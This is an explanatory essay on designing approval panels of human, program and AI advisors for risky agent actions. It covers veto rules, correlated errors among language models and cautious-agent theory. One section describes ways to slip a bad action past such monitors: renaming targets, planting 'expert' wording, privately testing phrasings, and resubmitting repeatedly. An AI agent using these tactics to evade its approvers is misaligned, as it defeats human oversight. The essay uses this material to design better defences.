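When the loss is 1,000 times the gain, the company should therefore act if the program and at least one other advisor approve. This rule gives only the program a veto. No k-of-n threshold can do this, because a threshold treats every approval alike. A veto is worth giving to an advisor whose rejection is strong evidence that an action is bad, which rules out advisors who often reject good actions.

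### The unilateralist's curse and its mirror image

Often nobody has set a threshold and anyone who can act may do so, which amounts to a 1-of-n rule. Many people in the nineteenth century could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one, the grazier Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two in 1859. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this example to explain why well-meaning people who decide separately will take too many harmful actions.

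In a model by Bostrom and colleagues, an action has a true value, positive or negative, for everyone. Each of N people estimates that value with a random error that averages zero, and acts if the estimate is above zero. No individual is biased, but the action happens if the highest estimate is above zero, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, one person working alone would wrongly act about 16% of the time, and at least one of four people would do so about 50% of the time. They call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

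The opposite case is a group in which any member can block the action. The member with the lowest estimate then decides, and the lowest of several estimates tends to be too low. Bostrom and colleagues call this the same problem with the sign reversed. An action with a true value of +1 faces about a 50% chance of a veto from at least one of four honest people. In the deletion example, the share of good actions that a unanimous panel blocks rises from 10% with one advisor to 41% with five and 65% with ten. Each added veto-holder makes a wrongful block more likely, even if all of them want the same thing and are equally competent.

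A veto is weak evidence that the person who cast it is hostile or selfish. In 2011 the United States vetoed a draft Security Council resolution condemning Israeli settlements, saying the resolution would get in the way of peace talks. Bostrom and colleagues note that some Council vetoes presumably reflect national interests, while others may reflect honest disagreement about the common good. You can't tell which from a single vote, and honest disagreement will produce more vetoes as more members gain the power to cast them.

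Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people share their information before deciding, or hold a majority vote, which in effect uses the middle estimate and so isn't thrown off by one extreme opinion. If people can't communicate, each can allow for the unilateralist's curse by asking what the action is worth assuming everyone else disagrees, since only then does their own choice matter. In one version of the model, where true values are centred on zero and errors are as large as the spread of those values, each person should act only if their estimate is above 0.54 when there are two people, and above 1 when there are four.

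By symmetry, each of four veto-holders in that model should block an action only if their estimate is below −1. A mildly unfavourable impression isn't enough, because a veto changes the outcome only if the other three all thought the action was worth taking. This threshold assumes that missing a benefit of 1 is as bad as causing a harm of 1, but the deletion panel faces harms hundreds or thousands of times larger than the benefits it might miss. For that panel, the tendency of many veto-holders to block is partly what the company wants, up to the limits calculated above.

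The main objection to the argument comes from history. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that much of what people now see as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped, and that a rule against acting alone might have kept Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret US history of the Vietnam War. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats this as a concession that the historical record doesn't support their argument. Bostrom and colleagues said only that the net effect is unclear, and that the successes of lone actors may be easier to remember than the failures.

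They also reply, more convincingly, that the curse can be real and still do good if other pressures already hold people back too much. The same reasoning applies to vetoes. Extra veto-holders may bring the panel closer to the right balance if deadlines push every advisor towards approving, but they worsen an existing bias against approval if every advisor fears blame for a mistake more than for a delay.

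In an earlier working paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), Sah and Stiglitz judged that the conditions under which polyarchies, which let people act alone, outperform hierarchies looked more plausible than the reverse. Firms forgo profits when they reject good projects, and a bad project often loses little more than the money invested in it. Few people would extend that conclusion from business investments to deleting a customer database, where a wrong approval could do much more harm than a wrong refusal.

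### How safety engineers choose a threshold

Chemical plants and pipelines have automatic systems that shut equipment down when, for example, the pressure gets too high. Such a system can fail to act in an emergency, which engineers call a *failure on demand*, or it can shut equipment down for no reason, which they call a *spurious trip*. Since shutting down is the safe default, a failure on demand corresponds to a wrongful approval and a spurious trip to a wrongful block.

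The names of the rules can mislead, because engineers count votes for shutting down. In *1-out-of-2* logic, either of two sensors can stop the plant. This is a unanimity rule for running, because the plant runs only while both sensors report that all is well. In *2-out-of-2* logic, both sensors must call for a shutdown, so either one can keep the plant running. *2-out-of-3* logic requires two votes either to shut down or to keep running. In general, an M-out-of-N rule for shutting down is an (N − M + 1)-out-of-N rule for running. Ye (2020) points out in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* that an industry technical report has the wrong formula for 2-out-of-4 systems because it doesn't make this conversion.

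Suppose hidden faults that would stop a sensor from reporting an emergency occur at a rate of λ per year in each sensor, and engineers test and repair all the sensors together every τ years. At time t after a test, the chance that a given sensor has such a fault is about λt. A 1-out-of-2 system fails only if both sensors are faulty, which has probability (λt)², or (λτ)²/3 when averaged over the interval between tests. A 2-out-of-2 system fails if either sensor is faulty, so its average is λτ. A 2-out-of-3 system fails if both sensors in any of the three pairs are faulty, so its average is three times (λτ)²/3, or (λτ)². *Calculation of system reliability metrics*, a set of course notes, gives these approximations, which hold when λτ is small.

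Let s be the rate at which one sensor gives false alarms, and m the average time to repair it. A 1-out-of-2 system trips whenever either sensor gives a false alarm, so its spurious trip rate is 2s. A 2-out-of-2 system trips only if the second sensor gives a false alarm before the first is repaired, so its rate is 2s²m. A 2-out-of-3 system has three pairs of sensors that can cause a trip this way, so its rate is 6s²m.

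The table is calculated for sensors that each develop a hidden fault once per century and raise a false alarm once per decade, with yearly tests and repairs that take three days.

| Shutdown rule | Failure on demand | Example | Spurious trip rate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 out of 1 | λτ/2 | 0.5% | s | every 10 years |
| 1 out of 2 | (λτ)²/3 | 0.003% | 2s | every 5 years |
| 2 out of 2 | λτ | 1% | 2s²m | every 6,100 years |
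| 2 out of 3 | (λτ)² | 0.01% | 6s²m | every 2,000 years |

A third sensor gives the plant most of the protection of 1-out-of-2 logic without its false alarms. But the very long gaps between spurious trips depend on the sensors failing independently. Engineers usually assume that some fraction β of all faults hits every sensor at once. This adds βλτ/2 to the chance of failure on demand for 1-out-of-2 and 2-out-of-3 systems, and βs to the rate of spurious trips for the two systems that need two false alarms to trip. If β is 5%, 1-out-of-2 and 2-out-of-3 systems fail on demand 0.028% and 0.034% of the time, but spurious trips come every 5 years with 1-out-of-2 logic and about every 180 years with 2-out-of-3.

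The 2-out-of-3 design also relies on someone repairing a sensor that disagrees with the other two. If nobody does, the next false alarm shuts the plant down. A company that uses a 2-out-of-3 rule for its advisors should likewise find out why one of them dissented, even though the action went ahead. The dissenter may be faulty, or may have noticed something the others missed.

Ye says spurious trips matter even in a plant that puts safety before production, because operators who see too many false alarms stop trusting the system and may switch it off, and every unnecessary restart is another chance for human error. People may also bypass a panel of advisors. Suppose the company's staff, tired of seeing a quarter of their good deletions blocked, bypass a unanimous panel for 1% of proposals, and these are as likely to be bad as any others. Then about 1.01% of bad actions go ahead, compared with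 0.725% under a 2-of-3 rule that nobody bypasses.

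## When can every advisor be wrong at once?

Even a panel that nobody bypasses will approve a bad deletion if all its advisors make the same mistake, perhaps because they read the same summary, share training data or each leave the careful checking to someone else. A *correlated error* is a mistake that several advisors make for the same reason. Requiring unanimity blocks most independent errors, since every advisor rarely makes one at the same time, but it blocks few correlated errors.

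### What one shared cause does to the numbers

Each advisor in the deletion example approves 5% of bad actions. Suppose a tenth of these errors come from a shared cause, so all the advisors approve the same 0.5% of bad actions. On the other 99.5%, they err independently 4.52% of the time, which keeps each advisor's total error rate at 5%. The chance that n advisors all approve a bad action is then 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0452ⁿ.

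| Advisors, all must approve | Bad actions allowed, errors independent | Bad actions allowed, a tenth of errors shared | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.70% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.51% | 27.1% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 0.5004% | 34.4% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.50002% | 41% |

Three unanimous advisors now allow about 40 times as many bad actions as they would if their errors were independent. A fourth advisor stops about nine more bad actions in every 100,000 but blocks about 7,300 more good ones in every 100,000.

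The shared cause also makes a unanimous yes less reliable. If 90% of proposals are good, the odds that a deletion was good after three approvals are now about 1,290 to 1, instead of 52,488 to 1. If deleting a useless volume saves $20, three approvals justify the deletion only when a mistake would cost less than about $26,000, down from $1.05 million. Unanimity is the best rule for three advisors only when a bad deletion costs between about 375 and 1,290 times what a good one gains. Above that range, the company shouldn't delete anything based on these advisors' approval.

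A fourth approval slightly lowers the odds that the action is good, to about 1,180 to 1. A bad action that three advisors have approved almost certainly triggers the advisors' shared flaw, so the fourth will approve it about 98% of the time, compared with 90% for a good action.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software reliable through *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write the same program, all the versions run side by side, and the majority's answer is used. They hoped that programs written independently would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

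Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Their instructors told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

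Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and the reported test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced only about 126. At least three failed together on 704 tests, which is the case that matters for a unanimous panel of three. The individual failure rates predict fewer than one such test in the million. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

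A failure meant any mismatch in 241 output values, so programs that failed together didn't necessarily give the same wrong answer. Still, many of the faults were the same. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different results once the computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways. Programs from both universities shared faults, as did the program by the most experienced real-time programmer.

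Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend beyond their one application, and that N-version programming may still work, though less well than the independence assumption predicts. Supporters of the method attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misstating what the study had done.

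Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) and got a very similar result. They gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-test screen. In a million tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes too big.

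Voting still helped. The average program failed 387 tests, while the average group of three programs voting by majority failed 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 tests and the worst group of three failed 419, so voting removed the failures unique to one program and left those that several shared.

Testing a panel for this kind of overlap takes many bad actions. To be 95% confident that three advisors together allow no more than 0.0125% of them, the company would need to show the panel about 24,000 bad deletions and have it approve none. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, make this argument about life-critical software, where the required failure rates are so low that no experiment can justify assuming independence. A smaller test is feasible, though. If the panel approved none of about 600 planted bad deletions,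 the company could rule out a shared flaw as large as 0.5% with the same confidence.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

AI models may not make independent errors as advisors, even if they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more. So did more accurate models, even after allowing for company and design.

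Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers. The graders tended to pass wrong answers that they would also have given, so a second model reviewing an agent's proposal could approve a bad one for the same reason.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce given their accuracy. Across 130 models on two sets of hard questions, this overlap between models from different developers grew with capability. All nine models used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. The similarity tests were all multiple-choice, and Goel and colleagues say this correlation doesn't show that similarity causes the bias.

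The pattern also appears in much stronger models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, against 0.20 for five small open-weight models. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. (The shared cause in the deletion example amounts to a correlation of only about 0.1.) On 300 pairs from a dataset of safety judgements, the three models were right 71% of the time on average, their errors correlated at 0.60, and their majority was right only 68% of the time.

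More capable models generally make more correlated errors, although three Gemini models were hardly more correlated than the small models on the safety pairs. Nobody has established why correlation rises with capability. Hossain and colleagues found that adjusting for question difficulty barely changed the result, and that fine-tuning small models with reinforcement learning didn't reproduce it.

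A unanimity rule fails only when every advisor is wrong, and these correlations between pairs of advisors can't determine how often that happens. Suppose three advisors each approve 50 of 1,000 bad deletions, and any two of them have 7 of those in common. If every pair shares the same 7, unanimity allows 7 bad deletions. If each pair shares a different 7, it allows none. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves in general that, with three or more models, no statistic built from pairs can determine how often they all fail together.

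Direct counts of joint failure are therefore more useful, and they vary a lot:

- Chen found that all 67 models tested were wrong on 17 of 330 competition maths problems, or 5.2%. The best single model was wrong on 16.4%, so the other 66 together caught about two-thirds of its mistakes. With only 17 events, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.
- On 130 multiple-choice science questions there was no case where all of the 52 models Chen compared were wrong. But on 79 questions from the same set with the answer options removed, every model was wrong on 10.
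- In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those unanimous answers were wrong. Independent judges would almost never agree on a wrong answer. The reference answers came from polling 100 people per item, some of whom disagreed, so a few "errors" may be fair readings.
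- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

The Colombian result is worse for majority voting than for vetoes, because a lone correct model is outvoted under majority rule but can stop the group under a unanimity rule. All 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of questions, a sixth of the best model's error rate. However, giving each of the 15 a veto would also block many correct answers. These studies all measure answering questions or comparing texts, so the rates for approving dangerous actions could be quite different.

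### Getting a bad action through without corrupting anyone

Someone who wants a bad action approved can exploit a weakness that all the advisors share. Suppose the engineer and the AI model both judge a volume largely by its name, and the program looks up that name in a list of live systems. An agent that renames a live volume "old-test-copy" before proposing to delete it may get all three to approve without tampering with any of them.

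Wording can work the same way on language models. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a sentence attributing a wrong option to an expert shifted every model tested toward that option. On questions the models otherwise answered correctly, Gemma followed the "expert" 66% of the time, and Claude and Qwen 37%. The study can't separate the effect of the expert from that of the sentence's other wording, but an attacker could use the sentence without knowing which part works.

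If the advisors are publicly available models, a proposer can also privately try thousands of wordings on copies of them and submit only one that they all approve. The company sees only that request. An agent might do something similar without planning to deceive anyone, if its training rewarded it for getting proposals approved.

A simpler method is to keep resubmitting the action. Three independent advisors all approve a given bad action 0.0125% of the time. If each resubmission gets a fresh, independent judgement, the chance that the action passes at least once rises to 1.2% after 100 tries and 11.8% after 1,000. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the chance after 100 tries is 52%. If the system keeps each advisor's approval from one try to the next, the agent only has to win over each advisor once, and 100 tries succeed 98% of the time even under unanimity. That is a strong reason to void all approvals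 whenever a proposal fails.

A language model's answers to a repeated question often aren't independent, however. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that, of the science questions compared, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong about 28% in every replication that included them, and about 50% in at least one. Resending a proposal in the same words may therefore help an attacker less than the 1.2% suggests, while rewording it may help more.

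### Choosing advisors that fail differently

In the deletion example with a shared cause, adding a fourth advisor with the same flaw leaves the share of bad actions allowed at 0.50%. If the fourth advisor lacks the flaw and errs independently 5% of the time, the share falls to about 0.025%. Even if it approved half of all bad actions, an advisor without the flaw would cut the share to 0.25%, so a mediocre advisor with different weaknesses helps much more here than an excellent one with the same weaknesses.

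Using models from different companies only partly reduces the risk of shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found that errors of strong models from different providers were about as correlated as those of Gemini models with each other (0.42 against 0.40). Pairing a strong model with a small open-weight one gave a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. If an advisor that rejected a third of good deletions joined a unanimous panel of three, the share of good deletions approved would fall from 73% to 49%. It may be better to let such an advisor request a closer look than to give it a veto.

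There may be an easier way to find models that differ. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by compressing their answers to the same open-ended prompts together. Answers that share more patterns compress better. On ten unrelated benchmarks, the most different pairs had about half as much shared failure beyond chance as the most similar pairs. The relationship was modest, and even the most different pairs shared more failures than expected by chance.

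Giving advisors different information can do more to prevent a shared error than replacing the advisors. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), a paper on a system of AI agents that hunts for software defects, reports that more than 80 agents endorsed a security hole that didn't exist. One real test disproved it. The agents had all reasoned from the same assumptions, so another 80 would probably have agreed with them.

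In the deletion example, the program should check whether anything has read from or written to the volume in the past month, since renaming the volume can't change that record. The engineer could look up who created the volume, and the AI model could read the command without seeing the agent's explanation of why it's safe. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same logic to AI safety techniques in general. Using several adds no protection over using one if they all fail under the same conditions.

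When advisors have information the proposer lacks, the proposer also finds it harder to rehearse privately, because it can't test a wording against records it can't see or an engineer it can't consult.

A limit on resubmissions deals with repeated asking, but banning second attempts would be too strict. If each try gets an independent judgement, allowing three tries under unanimity lets through 0.0375% of bad actions and blocks only 2% of good ones. That is better on both counts than the 2-of-3 rule, which lets through 0.725% and blocks 2.8%. The advantage shrinks if advisors repeat their first answer or if most errors come from shared flaws.

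The limit has to apply to the action, identified by its target and effect, or an agent can reset it by rewording the request. It also has to cover all the agents working for the same user. Advisors should see earlier rejections and the reasons for them, and a further attempt should need new evidence. An agent that gets three approvals for a bad deletion on its hundredth try will have collected about 280 rejections, and counting those as well makes it clear that the three approvals aren't a consensus.

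## How can disagreement tell an agent to stop and ask?

So far, when the three advisors have disagreed about a deletion, the company has counted their votes to decide whether to act. It could instead treat a split vote as a reason to ask someone who knows more. *Abstention* means declining to act or answer, often in order to ask someone else. A *mentor* is a trusted person or policy that an agent can ask to choose the action.

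The three advisors split on 27% of good deletions and 14% of bad ones, so if 90% of proposals are good, about a quarter of all proposals would go to the mentor. If the mentor never makes mistakes, the share of good actions blocked falls from 27.1% under unanimity to 0.1%, and the share of bad actions allowed stays at 0.0125%. If the mentor is only as good as the advisors and errs independently of them, the company allows exactly as many bad actions and blocks exactly as many good ones as it would under the 2-of-3 rule without a mentor.

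A single agent can use disagreement in the same way by keeping several models of the world that fit what it has seen so far and treating each one as an advisor.

### Changing course only when every model favours it

Economists usually assume that a rational person has one probability for each possible event and can therefore compare any two options. In *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002, first circulated in 1986), Bewley dropped the assumption that people can compare every pair of options. A person then has a set of probability distributions instead of one, and prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under all of them. Bewley also assumed *inertia*, meaning that people stay with the status quo unless they prefer an alternative.

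Suppose deleting an unused volume saves $20 and deleting a live one costs $5,000. One model gives a 1% chance that the volume is live, and another gives a 0.1% chance. Deleting has an expected loss of about $30 under the first model and an expected gain of about $15 under the second. Since the models disagree, the company leaves the volume alone.

As with the unanimity rule, the result depends on what counts as the status quo. Bewley says that inertia is an extra assumption, consistent with rationality but not implied by it. Without it, someone who chose arbitrarily between options they couldn't compare might swap A for B, B for C and C for A, paying a little each time. With inertia, they swap only when the new option is better under every probability, so a series of unexpected offers can't bring them back to where they started.

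The *maxmin* rule, which Gilboa and Schmeidler formalized in 1989, also uses a set of probabilities but always picks an option. It finds each option's lowest expected value across the set, then picks the option whose lowest value is highest.

If the status quo has a certain outcome, as in the $5,000 example, maxmin and Bewley's rule both leave the volume alone. They can differ when doing nothing is also risky. Suppose the disk is nearly full, deleting the volume would prevent an outage, and an outage would cost $2,000. These are the expected costs under two models, leaving aside the $20:

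| Model | Chance volume is live | Chance disk fills | Cost of deleting | Cost of keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.5% | $50 | $10 |
| B | 0.1% | 5% | $5 | $100 |

Keeping the volume is better under Model A, so the company keeps it under Bewley's rule. Under maxmin, the company deletes it, because the worst-case cost is $50 for deleting and $100 for keeping. Maxmin therefore doesn't give each model a veto over change, since it picks the option with the least bad worst case, even when that option is a change.

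*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) describes Bewley's rule as a panel of experts who each hold a veto, and maxmin as a way to decide when the panel can't. It cites a theorem by Gilboa and three co-authors showing that maxmin is the only rule that ranks every pair of options, agrees with the experts whenever they are unanimous, and prefers a sure outcome to an uncertain one unless the experts unanimously favour the uncertain one.

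### Why a worst-case plan can fall apart

Maxmin can lead someone to make a plan that they will want to abandon whatever they learn. Bastianello and colleagues show this with an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or green in an unknown mix. A person can bet on red or green, or on blue or green, for the same prize. These are the lowest chances of winning under any mix:

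| Bet | Before the draw | After learning the ball isn't green |
|---|---|---|
| Red or green | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Blue or green | 2/3 | 0 |

Before the draw, maxmin favours the bet on blue or green, which wins two-thirds of the time whatever the mix. Now suppose the person will hear whether the ball is green before the bets pay out. If it is green, both bets win, so the person has no reason to prefer either. If it isn't, there might be no blue balls, in which case the ball must be red, so maxmin favours the bet on red or green and the person would pay to switch.

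The preference reverses because maxmin can use a different worst case at each stage. At first, the worst mix for the red-or-green bet has 60 blue balls. Once green is ruled out, the worst mix for the blue-or-green bet has no blue balls.

Bastianello and colleagues fix the plan by adding experts to the panel. Each new expert combines one original expert's probability for the news with the views other experts would hold after hearing it. With these additions, a person using maxmin favours red or green from the start and so never wants to switch.

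The repair has a serious drawback. One of the new experts is certain that the ball is red, although everyone knows that only 30 of the 90 balls are. As a result, the repaired rule prefers a bet on red, which has a known one-third chance of winning, to a bet on blue or green, which has a known two-thirds chance. Bastianello and colleagues accept this as a reflection of the greater ambiguity that the news creates. Others, whom they quote, think consistency over time is compelling only for choices that ambiguity doesn't affect. That view seems more reasonable here, because choosing a bet with half the known chance of winning doesn't seem careful.

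Bewley's rule doesn't need this repair because each expert updates separately in the ordinary way. So if all of them would favour an option whatever the news turned out to be, all of them favour it now.

### Answering only when every surviving hypothesis agrees

Bewley's rule takes the set of models as given, but in machine learning the set can come from data. Suppose a program is learning which volumes are rubbish, and three candidate rules fit the past examples: the volume has been idle for a month, its name contains "test", or its creator has left the company. If a new volume satisfies all three, the program can safely classify it as rubbish. If the volume has been idle for a month but is called "billing", the rules disagree, so the program asks the engineer and discards whichever rules turn out to be wrong.

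El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, analysed this method, which they call the *consistent selective strategy*. A *selective classifier* sorts cases into two groups but may decline to answer. Its *coverage* is the share of cases it answers, and its *risk* is the error rate among those. If the true rule is one of the candidates and all the training labels are correct, the labels never rule it out. It is therefore always one of the voters, so a unanimous answer must be right, just as it must be when a panel includes one sound advisor.

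They also proved that no other method that guarantees zero errors can answer more cases. If two surviving rules disagree on a case, either could be the true one, so any answer might be wrong.

Zero errors would be worthless if the classifier almost never answered, so the main result concerns coverage. With N candidate rules and m random training examples, coverage is at least 1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m, with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof takes four steps:

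1. Suppose the surviving rules still disagree on more than a share ε of cases.
2. For that to happen, all m training examples must have missed the region of disagreement, which has a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ for any particular set of survivors.
3. There are at most 2ᴺ possible sets of survivors, so the total probability is at most 2ᴺ(1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than 2ᴺe^(−εm).
4. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the largest share of cases on which the classifier might have to abstain.

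With 100 rules and 1,000 examples, coverage is at least 92.8% with 95% confidence. With 1,000 rules and the same 1,000 examples, the guarantee falls to 30.4%. A learner that must always answer needs examples in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rules, and with 100 rules and 1,000 examples its error rate is at most about 0.8%. In the worst case, the classifier may refuse 72 cases in every 1,000 to avoid about 8 errors.

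El-Yaniv and Wiener show that the bound can't improve much in general. If each candidate rule labels exactly one volume as rubbish, and a different one for each rule, every live volume in the training data eliminates at most one rule. When the number of candidate rules is infinite, coverage can be zero. For example, if the rules are all the straight lines that could separate two groups of points, then for some arrangements of points, any finite amount of data leaves lines that disagree about every new point. They prove that coverage is useful for less awkward data, such as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters.

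Straight lines also make the method practical, because the program doesn't have to list them all. It adds the new point to the training data with one label, then with the other, and checks each time whether a line could still separate the two groups. If both labels work, some surviving lines disagree and the program abstains.

When cases arrive one at a time, a learner can ask about each case on which its rules disagree. Each answer eliminates at least one rule, so a learner that starts with 100 rules asks at most 99 questions. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh developed a framework for learners like this, which must either predict accurately or admit that they don't know. They designed it for settings where a learner's own exploration affects the examples it sees, as it does for any agent that acts in the world.

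A single wrong label can break all these guarantees. If the engineer mistakes a live volume for rubbish, the learner discards the true rule, and the remaining rules may agree on a wrong answer. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) studied the case where no rule is perfect. They showed that, under some conditions, a learner can match the best rule in the class if it can abstain on some region, which shrinks as data accumulate. The exact method is computationally hard, so they used an approximation.

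### An agent that plans for the worst plausible world

Another way to tolerate noisy evidence is to lower a model's probability when it predicts badly, without discarding the model. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, used this approach to design a theoretical agent that avoids dangers its designers never thought of. The agent is pessimistic in that it judges each action by the lowest value that any plausible model gives it.

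The agent starts with a large collection of *world-models*. Each predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get, given everything that has happened so far and the action it takes. Each reward is a number from 0 to 1. At every step, the agent does the following:

1. It updates the probability of each world-model in light of what has happened.
2. It takes the most probable models in order until their total probability exceeds a fixed fraction β.
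3. It finds the policy, meaning a complete plan for acting, whose worst expected reward among those models is highest.
4. It decides whether to ask the mentor. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. It asks if this beats its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

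For example, suppose the agent can delete a volume now or copy it elsewhere first, and four world-models predict these rewards:

| Model | Probability | Delete now | Copy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | 20% | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| C | 7% | 0 | 0.70 |
| D | 3% | 0.90 | 0 |

Raising β gives a veto to less probable models. With β at 0.8, only models A and B count, and the agent deletes the volume because the worst case for deleting is 0.85, against 0.80 for copying first. With β at 0.95, model C also counts and the worst case for deleting falls to zero, so the agent copies the volume first. With β at 0.98, all four models count, both options have a worst case of zero, and the agent asks the mentor.

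The agent may also ask when β is 0.95. If it draws model A and a mentor model in which the mentor deletes the volume, the mentor would get 0.90, which is 0.20 more than the agent's worst-case value of 0.70. If the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, as in one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the agent would ask in 10% of such cases.

The agent replans at every step, so it can abandon earlier plans, as in the urn example. This doesn't weaken its safety guarantee, because the vetoes apply again each time.

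### How a prediction of zero reward works as a veto

The safety guarantee relies on the collection containing both the true world-model and altered copies of it. For any event that has never happened, such as losing a database and all its backups, one copy makes the same predictions as the true model until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Because the two models have made identical predictions so far, no evidence can have favoured either one, and the ratio of their probabilities has stayed fixed.

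If the twin's probability is greater than 1 − β, the agent must include it among the models that count, because the models it leaves out have a total probability of less than 1 − β. Any plan that immediately causes the event then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent either chooses a plan with a worst-case value above zero or, if there isn't one, asks the mentor. This works even if nobody has described the event to the agent or thought of it.

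The veto can fail if bad luck with the evidence makes the true model look improbable, since its twin's probability falls with it. The chance that the true model's probability ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. From this, Cohen and Hutter derive the probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time:

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E × w)

Here w is the starting probability of the true model and c_E is the fixed ratio between the twin's probability and the true model's, so their product is the twin's starting probability. If this product is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 0.99999999. With β at 0.999, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing.

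Cohen and Hutter suggest a partial remedy, letting the mentor act for a long time first so that the true model becomes much more probable. This raises w but can't change c_E. If the twin starts out a million times less probable than the true model, it stays that way, and β still has to be extremely close to 1. If more complicated models start with lower probabilities, the guarantee is therefore hardest to obtain for events that are complicated to describe.

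The veto also applies to good events. An agent this cautious won't be the first to use a better storage system, because the collection also contains a twin that predicts zero reward after that event. Only the mentor can use it first, and once the mentor has done so and received some reward, the evidence rules out that twin. But a narrower event, such as using the new system for customer records, still has its own twin.

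Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the cautious agent gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the chance that it asks for help approaches zero. It can also do better than the mentor. If the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives twice as much reward, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

This approach requires a mentor who can be trusted to act safely, but the mentor doesn't have to recognise danger in someone else's plan. That is an advantage over asking people to approve an agent's proposals, because an engineer who would never delete a live database might still approve an unfamiliar command that deletes one.

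The guarantees have three main limits. First, the true model of the world must be in the collection, and the event must be simple enough to compute for its twin to be there as well. Second, the results on reward hold only in the long run. Cohen and Hutter note that firm limits on an agent's losses are impossible in general, because some mistakes can't be undone. Third, the calculation is intractable except with very simple collections of models, so practical systems use cruder substitutes, such as a few neural networks that estimate the value of each action.

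### An imitator that acts only as far as its models agree

An agent that only copies its mentor doesn't need rewards or a model of the world. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a cautious imitator for situations where a learner can't start again after a failure. Earlier theory assumed that it could, like a driving program that gets a new car after every crash.

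The imitator keeps a collection of models of the mentor, each giving the probability that the mentor would take any action. It updates the probability of each model only on actions that the mentor chose. It selects a top set, which contains every model whose probability is at least α times the total probability of that model and all more probable ones. A smaller α lets in more models. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the mentor with the remaining probability.

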